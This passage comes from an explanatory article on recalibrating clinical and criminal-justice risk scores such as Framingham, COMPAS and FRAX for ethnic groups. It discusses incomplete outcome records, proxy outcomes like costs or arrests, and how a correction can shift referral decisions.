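Swaminathan and colleagues also criticise corrections by ethnic group. One team found that the Framingham heart-risk model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and another found that it underestimated risk for Indigenous Australians. Both teams adjusted the model without investigating the cause. Changing a model's baseline for one ethnic group has the same effect as adding race to the formula, which many doctors now reject unless there is a strong causal reason.

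Advice to recalibrate for "local" patients has a similar weakness, because nobody has defined local. Swaminathan and colleagues think that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. Not every hospital could run its own check either, since about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. Deciding which patients count as local is another case of the reference class problem. Knowing the cause of an error would help to solve it by showing which patients share that cause.

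Causes are often uncertain. Many of the explanations Swaminathan and colleagues list are plausible suggestions from the original researchers, such as changes in diet or statin use, and it's unclear how many anyone has tested. A wrong explanation could lead to a bad correction.

### Outcomes that the records miss

Recalibration is most dangerous when the records are less complete for one group than for another. Among veterans with at most one recorded diagnosis, higher scores for the combined outcome did not correspond to more recorded events. Dhaubhadel and colleagues point out that these veterans are unlikely to have an attempt or overdose recorded, because data on those events come from the department's own medical files. Data on suicides come from a national death index, and the suicide predictions for this group were well calibrated. Recalibrating the combined score to match the files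 could lower people's risk estimates simply because their doctors know little about them.

Scores used in courts have a similar problem, since checks of tools such as COMPAS count new arrests, not new crimes. Suppose 40 of every 100 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police arrest 30 of those 40 in the first and 20 in the second. A score calibrated on arrests within each neighbourhood would average 30% in the first and 20% in the second. It would pass the calibration check even though people in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate.

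A score can also be calibrated for the wrong outcome. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra care in the United States. At the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Recalibrating the cost predictions would not have solved this disparity, because costs were a poor measure of who needed care.

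Even deaths, which hospitals record reliably, can reflect decisions about care. Ryder and colleagues had no data on decisions to limit treatment after a stroke. If such decisions were more common for Jewish patients, they could explain some of the extra deaths. A recalibrated score would then count the effect of those decisions as part of the patients' medical risk.

### Patients who need a score now

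Until researchers can fully explain why the heart score is too low for Malay women, some of these women will miss treatment that could prevent a heart attack. Other experts therefore advise hospitals to consider updating a model whenever they find it poorly calibrated. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration would help in many of their scenarios, and that the expertise and data needed to find causes may be unavailable, but they object to recalibrating automatically.

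Much of the disagreement disappears if hospitals first check whether they record the outcome equally well for each group. This is usually easier than finding out why a score is wrong. If the records are sound and the error is large, a provisional correction seems better than continuing to use a misleading score. The hospital can keep looking for the cause and replace the correction later.

Checking a score by group also means checking how a correction changes decisions. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) examines a score that a New York hospital group uses to refer patients to dietitians. The score overestimated the risk of malnutrition by an average of 24 points for women and 15 for men. Recalibration cut these errors to one point for women and two for men. But the recalibrated score identified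 only 35% of malnourished patients, down from 75%, and only 27% of malnourished women.

Recalibration lowered the probabilities, so fewer patients reached the threshold for a referral. This led to far fewer false alarms, but more malnourished patients were missed. Liou and colleagues expect that a lower threshold would identify more of them. A hospital that recalibrated the probabilities but kept the old threshold could harm the women whose scores it had corrected.

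Experts disagree about whether FRAX, the fracture score that Barda and colleagues corrected, should use race at all. The American version gives different results for people of different races. The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR, 2024) advised doctors to consider telling Asian, black and Hispanic patients that their risk may be higher than the calculator shows, and called for more representative data.

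Kanis defends the separate versions in *Race specific FRAX models are evidence based and support equitable care*. African Americans have about half the hip fracture risk of white Americans of the same age, sex and bone density. If that is right, a score that ignores race will be too high for black patients, too low for white patients or both, unless it includes other information that accounts for the difference. But the statistic doesn't explain the difference, and as an average it may not fit every black patient.

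Removing race might change fewer treatment decisions than this dispute suggests. ReachMD's *Evaluating the Impact of a Race-Neutral US FRAX Model* (2025) describes an analysis of national survey data in which net eligibility for treatment changed by less than 5%. More black, Hispanic and Asian patients qualified, and slightly fewer white patients did. These gains and losses partly cancel in the net figure, so the change within a single group could be larger.
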